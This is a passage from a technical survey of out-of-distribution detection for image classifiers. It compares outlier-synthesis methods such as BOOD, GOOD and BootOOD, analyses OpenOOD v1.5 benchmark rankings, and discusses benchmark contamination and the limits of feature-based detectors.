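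### NCIS and BOOD: choosing better embeddings

Two later methods keep the image generator but choose the embeddings differently. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work directly in the diffusion model's own embedding space, so they do not have to align a separate encoder with it. Their method, NCIS, also drops the assumption that each class has a simple shape there. It learns an invertible, volume-preserving function *g* that depends on the class *c* and maps a curved cloud of embeddings onto a simpler one. A change of variables normally rescales densities, but a volume-preserving function leaves them unchanged:

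$$p(z\mid c)=p_{\text{simple}}(g_c(z))$$

A point in the low-density edge of the simple cloud therefore corresponds to an equally unlikely point at the edge of the real class, even if the class is bent or elongated. On ImageNet-100, NCIS had an FPR95 of 33.9%, compared with 38.8% for Dream-OOD. Doorenbos and colleagues credit both changes but also identify data pre-processing as an important design choice, so better outliers may not fully explain the difference.

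BOOD looks for outliers at the boundary between classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, start from Dream-OOD's text-aligned embeddings and repeatedly change each one so as to increase the classification loss:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the correct class *y*, and each step changes every coordinate by $\alpha=0.015$. The number of steps until the predicted class changes measures how close an image is to the decision boundary. BOOD selects the 5% of embeddings that need the fewest steps, pushes them two steps past the boundary, and decodes them with Stable Diffusion into 1,000 images per class. The classifier then trains with the same losses as in Dream-OOD.

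VOS creates outliers where ID data are rare, while BOOD creates them just past the classifier's decision boundaries. For example, a cat embedding pushed just past the boundary with dogs is a good stand-in for a fox. If it is pushed too far, it resembles a dog, and the classifier learns to reject dogs, which are an ID class. Consistent with this, Liao and colleagues found that detection got worse when they continued more than two steps past the boundary.

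Their ablation on CIFAR-100 separates the selection of embeddings from the pushing.

| Embeddings decoded into images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary, not pushed | 99.61 | 7.83 |
| Chosen at random, pushed across | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| Closest to the boundary, pushed across | 10.67 | 97.42 |

In the first row, the embeddings have not moved, so they produce pictures of ID classes and the detector learns to reject what it should accept. Its AUROC of 7.8% means that it ranks an OOD image above an ID image 92% of the time. The baseline without outliers is the energy score in the main comparison, which had an FPR95 of 80.2%. Pushing random embeddings already improves on that a great deal, and starting from the closest ones helps almost as much again, perhaps because a short path changes less about the image.

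### GOOD: steering the image generator

GOOD leaves the embedding of the prompt alone and intervenes while the image is forming. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, start Stable Diffusion with an ordinary prompt for an ID class. At each denoising step they estimate the finished image $\hat x_0$, pass it through a classifier trained on the ID data, and move the unfinished image $x_t$ a little in the direction

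$$\rho\,\nabla_{x_t} G(\hat x_0)$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the push. *G* is either the negative energy score or the distance to the *k*-th nearest training image in feature space, so half of this method too rests on a distance score. The pushes make the image look less and less familiar to the classifier. Gao and colleagues combine 25 settings of the push size, which gives them a mixture of slightly odd and very odd images. They then fine-tune the classifier with cross-entropy and the yes-or-no loss on 23,000 generated images.

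The finished method also has a new detection score, and the ablation on ImageNet-100 shows how much of the result comes from it.

| Outliers and score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 48.68 | 89.46 |
| Energy guidance only, energy score | 32.23 | 92.29 |
| Distance guidance only, energy score | 32.93 | 91.98 |
| Both kinds of guidance, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| Both kinds of guidance, combined score | 17.70 | 96.28 |

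The generated images lower FPR95 by about 18 points. Either kind of guidance achieves most of that alone, and using both adds only one or two points. The remaining 13 points come from the score, which is a weighted average of the nearest-neighbour distance and the energy. The weight on the distance is

$$w=1-\exp\bigl(-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})\bigr)$$

where $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances in the test set and in held-out ID images, and *a* is a constant. The detector therefore needs a whole test set before it can score a single image. Benchmarks test one OOD dataset at a time, so the weight can also adapt to each dataset, which a detector in use could not do if unfamiliar images arrived one by one among familiar ones. The 30.8% is the fairer figure to set beside the other synthesis methods.

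### What the generated images teach

The table gives average FPR95 for ResNet-34 classifiers, as reported by Liao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 80.19 | 48.68 |
| VOS | 73.98 | 49.02 |
| NPOS | 46.68 | 44.00 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31 | 38.76 |
| NCIS | – | 33.89 |
| BOOD | 10.67 | 35.37 |
| GOOD, energy score | – | 30.82 |
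| GOOD, combined score | 19.50 | 17.68 |

The benefits vary greatly between the two datasets. BOOD's lead over Dream-OOD is 30 points on CIFAR-100 but three on ImageNet-100. VOS does no better on ImageNet-100 than the energy score without outliers. GOOD's result on CIFAR-100 is not comparable with the others in that column, because its classifier already had an FPR95 of 48.3% before training on any generated images.

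Results on iSUN, a set of scenes shrunk to CIFAR's size, suggest that the large gains on CIFAR-100 may partly come from classifiers learning to recognise traces of shrinking. Stable Diffusion usually produces images 512 pixels wide, which have to be shrunk to 32 pixels for a CIFAR classifier, and iSUN images could share the traces this leaves. FPR95 on iSUN was 72.5% for VOS and 51.7% for NPOS, which work with features, but 1.1% for Dream-OOD, 0.2% for BOOD and between 0.1% and 0.8% for GOOD, which all work with generated images. Shrunken Flickr photographs may offer the same shortcut in OE.

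FodFoM also trains on generated images but does not fit this pattern, with an FPR95 of 33.1% on iSUN. Traces of shrinking also cannot explain BOOD's ablation, since the randomly chosen embeddings went through the same image generator. However, Gao and colleagues found that a 128-pixel generator worked better on CIFAR-100 than the 512-pixel one, with an FPR95 of 19.5% compared with 25.7%, which they attribute to information lost in resizing. A direct check would be to generate ordinary pictures of the ID classes, shrink them in the same way and see whether the detector flags them.

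Generating images also takes a long time. Liao and colleagues report that BOOD and Dream-OOD each took almost 17 hours on CIFAR-100, including 7.5 hours to generate the images. NPOS took 31 minutes on ImageNet-100, although that run fine-tuned only the last part of a pretrained network.

### BootOOD: mixing the features of known classes

At the other extreme, *BootOOD* needs neither an image generator nor a model of the data. It first trains an ordinary classifier until neural collapse sets in. It then takes the features of two images from different classes and mixes them in random proportions:

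$$h_{\text{mix}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$$

The mixtures lie between classes, exactly where the fox in the CIDER argument should fall. They are also closer to the overall mean of the features. If the class means have collapsed completely and lie at a distance *m* from the overall mean, a mixture of two of them lies at a distance

$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{C-1}\right)}$$

With ten classes, the midpoint between two class means is two-thirds as far from the centre as the means are. BootOOD uses this difference as its training signal. A small additional network, the radius head, learns to sort mixtures into several target distances, all smaller than that of ID features. A squared-error loss pulls each mixture towards its target, and another term discourages mixtures from pointing towards any class. BootOOD trains on ID images with ordinary cross-entropy and drops the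 radius head after training.

On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by 4.2% without the distance losses, by 2.6% without the initial training phase and by 0.7% without the direction term. The mixtures therefore improve detection beyond what ordinary training achieves. They also did not lower the classifier's accuracy, which was 78.9%, compared with 77.2% for the original network.

It is less clear that *BootOOD*'s synthetic outliers work as intended. If training makes OOD features shorter, feature length should be a good detection score. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, it was the best of five scores, with an AUROC of 92.4%. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 43.1%, which is worse than chance, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities did best at 83.1%. MSP did best on 200 ImageNet classes. *BootOOD* reports the best score for each dataset and selects it using only ID validation images, which cannot show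 how well a score separates ID from OOD.

The training procedure offers a possible explanation. It scales each mixture to length one before measuring its distance from the overall mean, which discards most of the shortening that the formula predicts. It also picks the target distance at random, whatever the proportions of the mixture, so on average the squared-error loss pulls all mixtures towards the same distance. The improvement on CIFAR-100 may come more from general regularisation of the features than from learning about length. Researchers could test this by giving the mixtures random target distances both above and below that of the ID features.

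## How do the methods rank when tested under one protocol?

Most published results for CIDER, outlier exposure and the synthesis methods come from researchers comparing their own method with others. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of test sets. Some researchers had trained or tuned their detectors on OOD test data, which makes results look better than they would be in use. OpenOOD v1.5 runs about forty detectors through the same tests.

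### The rules of OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four parts, one for each set of ID data.

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
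| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | Same as for ImageNet-200 | None |

ImageNet-1K is the full set of a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset that takes less compute to train on. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K's classes come from. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images.

Detectors with adjustable settings may be tuned only on separate validation images. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes not used in the test. For ImageNet, they are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

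The auxiliary outliers must not share classes with the OOD test sets. They did in the first version of OpenOOD, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR's classes. They could not find suitable outliers for ImageNet-1K, so outlier exposure has no result for that dataset.

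These rules prevent overlap in classes but not in sources. The CIFAR outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet, so they may share a photographic style or traces of the same processing. The validation images also come from collections that supply test images. Either overlap could raise a detector's score without making it better at recognising unfamiliar classes in general.

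Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs by default, but they kept a method's official settings where possible. They averaged three training runs for each method, except on ImageNet-1K, where each result comes from a single ResNet-50 that they either downloaded or fine-tuned for 30 epochs.

### The ranking changes with the dataset

The table gives AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it. VOS and NPOS have no ImageNet-1K results because they needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had.

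| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
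| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |
| VOS | 87.70 / 90.83 | 80.93 / 81.32 | 82.51 / 91.00 | – |
| NPOS | 89.78 / 94.07 | 78.35 / 82.29 | 79.40 / 94.49 | – |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 / 96.00 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 84.84 / 89.02 | – |

Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD AUROC on every benchmark where Zhang and colleagues could test it, but the highest far-OOD AUROC only on CIFAR-10. CIDER scores below the MSP baseline on near-OOD data in three of the four benchmarks and above it on far-OOD data in all four.

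The rankings of methods outside this table change just as much between datasets. ASH, a post-hoc method that removes most of a network's late activations and simplifies the rest, did best on ImageNet-1K, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, well below MSP. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image is rotated, had the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-100, at 88.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that special training helps mainly on small datasets, while post-hoc scores on an ordinary classifier do best on ImageNet-1K. They suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger networks or longer training.

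A detector's results can depend heavily on the test set. The multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reached only 60.4% on near-OOD and 73.9% on far-OOD data in the CIFAR-10 test, although the original study had reported a very low error rate on images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues list that study among those that used test samples to choose settings.

Ordinary data augmentation can matter as much as the choice of detector. AugMix, which trains on blends of an image and altered copies of it, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by 1.5 points with MSP and by 4.0 points with ASH. AugMix with ASH reached 82.2%, the highest near-OOD AUROC Zhang and colleagues obtained on that benchmark. They suspect that varied training images make a network rely less on details that happen to accompany a class.

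### Where outlier exposure gets its lead

The CIFAR-100 average combines very different results on the two near-OOD sets. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's AUROC values on each test set for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD set | MSP | Nearest neighbours | CIDER | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.47 | 77.02 | 67.55 | 76.70 |
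| Tiny ImageNet | 82.07 | 83.34 | 78.65 | 99.89 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.08 | 82.36 | 68.14 | 80.68 |
| House numbers | 78.42 | 84.15 | 97.17 | 84.37 |
| Textures | 77.32 | 83.66 | 82.21 | 82.18 |
| Places365 | 79.22 | 79.43 | 74.43 | 78.39 |

Outlier exposure separates Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly, but on CIFAR-10 images it does slightly worse than MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet. The two sets share no classes, so the network cannot simply have memorised the test classes, but it may have learned to recognise how ImageNet photographs look when shrunk to CIFAR's size.

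MixOE used the same outliers but reached only 83.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Blending the outliers with ID images may weaken the traces that help identify a shrunken photograph.

Outlier exposure's lead on CIFAR-10 cannot come from Tiny ImageNet alone. Its near-OOD AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, is 94.8%. Because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, outlier exposure must have scored at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, which is above MSP's average of 88.0%.

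On ImageNet-200, where the training outliers are other ImageNet classes, outlier exposure beat MSP by 2.0 points on SSB-hard and 1.1 on NINCO, but was 1.1 points worse on far-OOD data. It lowered classification accuracy by only about half a point on each of the three benchmarks. UDG, another method that uses outliers, sorts a mixed collection of unlabelled images by clustering them, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

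### Why CIDER looks weaker here

On CIFAR-100, CIDER's average far-OOD AUROC in the benchmark is 80.5%, about seven points below the 87.7% average that Ming and colleagues reported in the original study. The benchmark average depends heavily on the house-number dataset. Without that dataset, CIDER averages 74.9%, compared with 77.5% for MSP and 81.8% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier.

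Kasarla and colleagues ran the network released with CIDER on OpenOOD's test sets and obtained a far-OOD average of 86.2%, so the change of test sets seems to account for only about 1.5 points of the difference. The remaining 5.7 points are the difference between that network's result and the result of the network Zhang and colleagues trained themselves.

The original encoder was a ResNet-34, while Zhang and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. Training length may also differ, because the original network trained for 500 epochs and the benchmark's default is 100. On house numbers and Places365, the retrained network did about as well as in the original study. On textures it reached 82.2%, compared with 90.4% in the original study. It did even worse on handwritten digits, which Ming and colleagues had not tested. Its result on digits had a standard deviation of four points across runs.

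Stronger baselines also affect the comparison. MSP's AUROC on Places365 was 74.2% in the original study and 79.2% under the shared protocol, even with a smaller network. Part of this difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 overlapping images from Places365.

A simpler explanation for the near-OOD result may be how CIDER was tuned. Ming and colleagues chose its prototype update factor using only far-OOD sets, so the choice did not account for performance on CIFAR-10 images. In their earlier version, which used a different factor and the Mahalanobis score, CIDER reached 77.0% on those images, against 67.6% here. The lower factor in the final version strengthens dispersion, which could be part of the problem. Confirming this would require a test that varies only the factor.

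On ImageNet-1K, CIDER is seven points worse than MSP on near-OOD data and seven points better on far-OOD data. Nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier shows the same pattern, with a loss and a gain of about five points. Much of the trade-off seems to come from measuring distance, and CIDER's training makes it somewhat larger. Across all four benchmarks, nearest neighbours without special training beat CIDER in five of the eight comparisons and practically tied with it in a sixth.

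### How much do synthetic outliers add?

VOS builds on the energy score, so the plain energy score is its natural baseline. The two have almost identical results.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| VOS | 87.70 / 90.83 | 80.93 / 81.32 | 82.51 / 91.00 |

VOS makes a difference of more than half a point only on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where it gains about 1.5 points. Du and colleagues found a five-point gain over the energy score, but they tested object-detection networks. The benefit largely disappears for ordinary classifiers under OpenOOD's rules.

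NPOS is a more informative comparison for CIDER because it replaces CIDER's dispersion loss with synthetic outliers. NPOS's near-OOD AUROC is 5.3 points higher than CIDER's on CIFAR-100 and about one point lower on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, NPOS has the best far-OOD result in the published comparison, 94.5%, but is below both CIDER and MSP on near-OOD data. CIDER's ImageNet-200 results varied by about 1.7 points between runs, so its near-OOD lead over NPOS there could be due to chance.

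The published comparison does not include Dream-OOD or the later methods that generate whole images, so their large reported gains have not been tested under its protocol. It also excludes density models. Zhang and colleagues restricted the benchmark to detectors built on a classifier because density models need their own architectures and training procedures. They also say that density models have not been shown to work at ImageNet's scale and are generally less competitive.

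OpenGAN is the closest method to a density model in the benchmark. It trains a generator and a discriminator on the classifier's features, then uses the discriminator as the detector. On CIFAR-10 it reached 53.7% on near-OOD and 54.6% on far-OOD data, barely above chance, and the far-OOD figure had a standard deviation of 15.5 points. These results suggest that the discriminator is hard to train, but they are not evidence about likelihood scores or their corrected versions.

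### Cost at test time

AUROC does not measure how long a detector takes to run. Zhang and colleagues timed each method on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Methods such as MSP took little longer than the classifier alone, because they only do simple arithmetic on its output. Nearest neighbours, CIDER, ASH and RotPred could take orders of magnitude longer.

Outlier exposure has an advantage here because it adds computation only during training and still uses the MSP at test time. CIDER requires both special training and a search through stored features at test time. Approximate search could make CIDER faster than the measured times.

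Stored features also raise a privacy problem, since an attacker may be able to recover information about the training images from them. This matters for a hospital that wants to share a detector but not its patients' scans. Zhang and colleagues also note that attackers can fool existing OOD detectors with deliberately altered inputs.

### Familiar classes that look different

The standard tests contain ID images that closely resemble the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector must also accept familiar classes after a covariate shift. The OOD images stay the same, but the ID images also include blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

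Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points for most methods. For MSP, near-OOD AUROC dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Detectors thus often treat an unfamiliar appearance as an unfamiliar class.

MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes and then into individual classes, declined least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Augmentation helped again, and the best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix with SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

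Rejecting an ID image can still be useful in this test, because the classifier labelled only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, compared with 76% of the standard ones. If a detector rejects a distorted dog that the classifier would have called a wolf, the rejection counts as an error in AUROC even though it prevented a wrong label. An engineer who cares mainly about wrong labels would want to know how many of the rejected ID images the classifier had misclassified.

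### OOD test images that show familiar classes

The opposite problem arises when an image in an OOD test set shows an ID class. *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, found that more than half the images in some commonly used OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ID classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate if these images score like ordinary ID images. Suppose a share *c* of the OOD test set is really ID, and the detector's AUROC on the true OOD images is *A*. A mislabelled image outscores an ordinary ID image half the time, so the measured value is

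$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)A+\frac{c}{2}$$

If 10% of the test images labelled out-of-distribution are actually in-distribution, a true AUROC of 95% becomes 90.5%, and one of 90% becomes 86%. Even a perfect detector cannot exceed 95%. FPR95 changes more, because the detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so it also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones. A true FPR95 of 20% would become 27.5%.

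Contamination of this kind shrinks the gaps between detectors without changing their order, provided the mislabelled images are typical ID images. In practice they may be unusual, such as a scene with a small dog in one corner. A detector that responds to the scene and misses the dog would be scored as correct for rejecting an ID image, which could change the order.

The two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200 give different impressions of distance-based methods. These AUROC values are again from Denipitiyage and colleagues.

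| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.38 | 86.29 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.03 | 86.10 |
| CIDER | 76.04 | 85.13 |
| Outlier exposure | 82.34 | 87.35 |

On NINCO, nearest neighbours is level with MSP, and CIDER is 1.2 points behind, which is about the standard deviation of CIDER's result. Most of the two distance methods' near-OOD deficit comes from SSB-hard, so the evidence that distance methods are weak on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200 rests largely on one test set. Random contamination cannot explain the wider gaps on SSB-hard, because it would narrow them. SSB-hard's categories may be closer to the ID classes.

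### Newer methods under the same protocol

RankOOD itself is a training method that uses no outliers. Its starting point is that a classifier's logits tend to put the classes in a typical order. An image of a dog usually has a higher logit for cat than for truck. Denipitiyage and colleagues find the typical order for each class and add a loss that rewards the network for reproducing it. If $f_{(1)},\dots,f_{(K)}$ are the logits of *K* classes, listed in their typical order, the probability of that order is

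$$P(\text{typical order})=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{f_{(i)}}}{e^{f_{(i)}}+e^{f_{(i+1)}}+\dots+e^{f_{(K)}}}$$

For three classes with the typical order dog, cat, truck, logits of 4, 3 and 0 give this order a probability of 0.69. Swapping the logits for cat and truck lowers the probability to 0.03, while the MSP is 0.72 in both cases. The order therefore carries information that the MSP does not. It would not help detect a fox that looks most like a dog and next most like a cat.

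RankOOD reached 85.3% on near-OOD and 92.1% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, higher than outlier exposure on both. On CIFAR-100 it reached 80.7% and 83.6%, compared with 73.1% and 80.5% for CIDER. The test images were the same, but Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs, five times the benchmark's default. They also fitted the weights in their detection score to validation data that included OOD images.

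Near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 remains especially hard to improve. Among the methods that use no outliers, the entropy-based score GEN has the highest AUROC there at 81.3%, one point above MSP, a method from 2016.

Two studies from 2026 try to improve post-hoc detection instead. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how sharply a network's loss curves around its trained weights. For a CIFAR-100 network, the largest curvature was 2.2 times as high on near-OOD data as on ID data and 7.4 times as high on far-OOD data. Computing this for every image would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature with respect to the features. Before the adjustment of feature length that FOLD adds, the total curvature of the energy function works out as

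$$\sum_c p_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2-\Bigl\lVert\sum_c p_c w_c\Bigr\rVert^2$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class *c* and $w_c$ is its weight vector in the last layer. This is the spread of the weight vectors, with likely classes counting most. It is zero if the network is certain of one class. If two classes each have a probability of one half, it is a quarter of the squared distance between their weight vectors, so hesitation between cat and truck counts for more than hesitation between cat and dog. Park and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 points of AUROC over earlier methods, at about the cost of running the classifier.

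In the other study, *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) tested post-hoc methods on ten ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's test sets, and the rankings depended strongly on the network. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five sets for a ResNet and three transformers. "Anti-coherence" is their own method.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | BEiTv2-B |
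|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.21 | 79.33 | 80.62 | 83.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.58 | 86.74 | 86.77 | 88.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.69 | 85.67 | 84.01 | 87.83 |
| ASH | 89.53 | 23.63 | 22.89 | 20.13 |
| SCALE | 90.24 | 63.58 | 68.31 | 66.84 |
| Anti-coherence | 90.65 | 83.29 | 82.92 | 86.00 |

The Mahalanobis score is the worst of the six on ResNet-50 and the best on all three transformers. ASH is one of the best on ResNet-50 but falls far below chance on the transformers. A ranking on ResNet-50, the network used for CIDER's ImageNet-1K results, is therefore weak evidence of how the same scores would rank on a transformer.

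Part of the explanation is the sign of the features. SCALE multiplies an image's features by $e^r$, where *r* is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. A ResNet's features are never negative. If they were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the denominator were the sum of the two largest, *r* would be 10/7, or about 1.43. Transformer features can be negative, so they can cancel in the sum. Features of 4, 3, −2 and −4 give an *r* of 1/7, although they are larger in magnitude overall.

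Kim and colleagues use absolute values, which raises the second result to 13/8, or 1.63. They then reduce *r* when many features work against the predicted class:

$$r_{\text{anti}}=r_{\text{abs}}-\lambda\,\frac{C_n}{C_p+C_n}$$

Here $C_p$ is the total contribution of the features that raise the predicted class's logit, $C_n$ is the total size of the contributions that lower it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The average AUROC over all ten networks rose from 71.3% with SCALE to 85.8% with the method. On CIFAR-100, however, the method did worse than several baselines.

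Across the ten networks, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on all seven with negative features and lost by at least 11 points on the three without them. The sign of the features cannot fully explain this, because Müller and Hein found Mahalanobis ahead on a ResNet-50, which has no negative features. How a network was trained probably matters too.

Large pretrained networks can also improve results. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers built on the same type of vision transformer. DINOv2, pretrained without labels and then fitted with a linear classifier on its features, beat the network trained only on ImageNet in every OOD test. CLIP, used without further training, was clearly better than the ImageNet network on far-OOD data but not consistently better on near-OOD data. Both DINOv2 and CLIP were pretrained on enormous image collections, which may have included many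 of the supposedly unfamiliar objects.

### Do the rankings hold outside natural photographs?

A change of task can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested simple scores on a network that estimates age from face photographs. With textures as OOD data, MSP had an AUROC of 58.4% and the energy score 45.3%. With scenes, MSP had 39.7% and the energy score 63.7%. Each score was worse than chance on one of the two sets, although neither textures nor scenes look like faces.

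*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extends standardised testing to medicine. Its three benchmarks cover microscope images of tissue, video frames from keyhole surgery and brain scans. Like the full-spectrum test, they include familiar classes with a changed appearance, as well as near-OOD and far-OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc methods and concluded that findings from natural photographs do not carry over to medical images. Their comparison does not show how CIDER, outlier exposure and VOS would rank, because all three change how the network trains and so are not post-hoc methods.

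*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason medical results can be hard to predict. Anthony and colleagues studied artefacts such as ink marks in photographs of skin. When a classifier had learned to base its predictions on reddish lesions, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink much more reliably than black ink. They recoloured the artefacts to check that other differences between the images were not responsible, and found similar effects with most of the detectors they tested.

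This contradicts the usual expectation that OOD inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. A possible explanation is that the classifier has learned to respond to red patches and largely ignores black ones. Black ink would then barely change the embedding, so a distance score would miss it. Two medical test sets with the same kinds of artefact could therefore rank detectors differently just because the ink differs in colour.

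## Which errors do all three approaches share?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses failures such as the overlooked black ink to object to OOD detection in general. The paper extends a position paper from ICML 2025. A feature distance measures whether an image's embedding is unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Neither is the probability that the image comes from another distribution, and a density model of the ID data cannot supply that probability by itself.

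### Features the classifier did not need

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 classes airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs, and the AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. To tell cats from vehicles, a network can rely on features that dogs share, such as fur. In a plot of the two main directions of the feature space, the dog images overlapped almost entirely with the cat images.

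Three such different classes are easy to tell apart, and a network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. Although the classifier had trained on examples from the same OOD set, it still made errors on the harder sets. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images from classes outside the ID set. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

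Li and colleagues call this shortfall an irreducible error for any method that uses the same features, but that is too strong, because their classifier can only separate the images with a flat boundary. Suppose that, along one feature, cats lie at −1, dogs at 1 and foxes at 0. No linear score can do better than an AUROC of 50%, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates foxes from cats and dogs perfectly. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores have curved boundaries, so the linear classifier's error does not limit them. In practice, the best of six existing detectors always did worse than the linear classifier, but nearest neighbours was not one of them.

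### The useful directions depend on the outliers

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may give it too little weight. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation from ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the two vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier.

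The best directions for one OOD set did not suit the others. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals. An engineer who does not know what the outliers will look like cannot choose directions this way.

Researchers can still recover some of the lost performance using only ID data. The relative Mahalanobis distance barely helped the transformers in these tests, but the tests did not include Mahalanobis++, which improves on the plain Mahalanobis score for most networks. Some of the error therefore comes from a poor description of the ID features.

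*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap with documents, text and images. The detector used 77 numbers that describe how an embedding changes when parts of a transformer are switched off. When scientific documents were the unseen class, a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD examples had an AUROC of 95.9%. A Mahalanobis score fitted to the same numbers for ID documents alone had an AUROC of 81.8%.

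Balachandran also traced one failure to the benchmark. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos because they were labelled OOD but were part of the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the networks, AUROC rose to 91.1%. An AUROC far below chance is therefore a reason to check the benchmark before concluding that the features are at fault.

### Would CIDER's embeddings avoid the problem?

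Li and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and general-purpose pretrained networks, but not CIDER. But CIDER's losses also depend only on the ID classes, so they do not directly reward the encoder for keeping features that don't help separate those classes. If all dogs lie exactly on the dog prototype, the embedding records no differences between dogs. A wolf may differ from a dog only in features that training has discarded.

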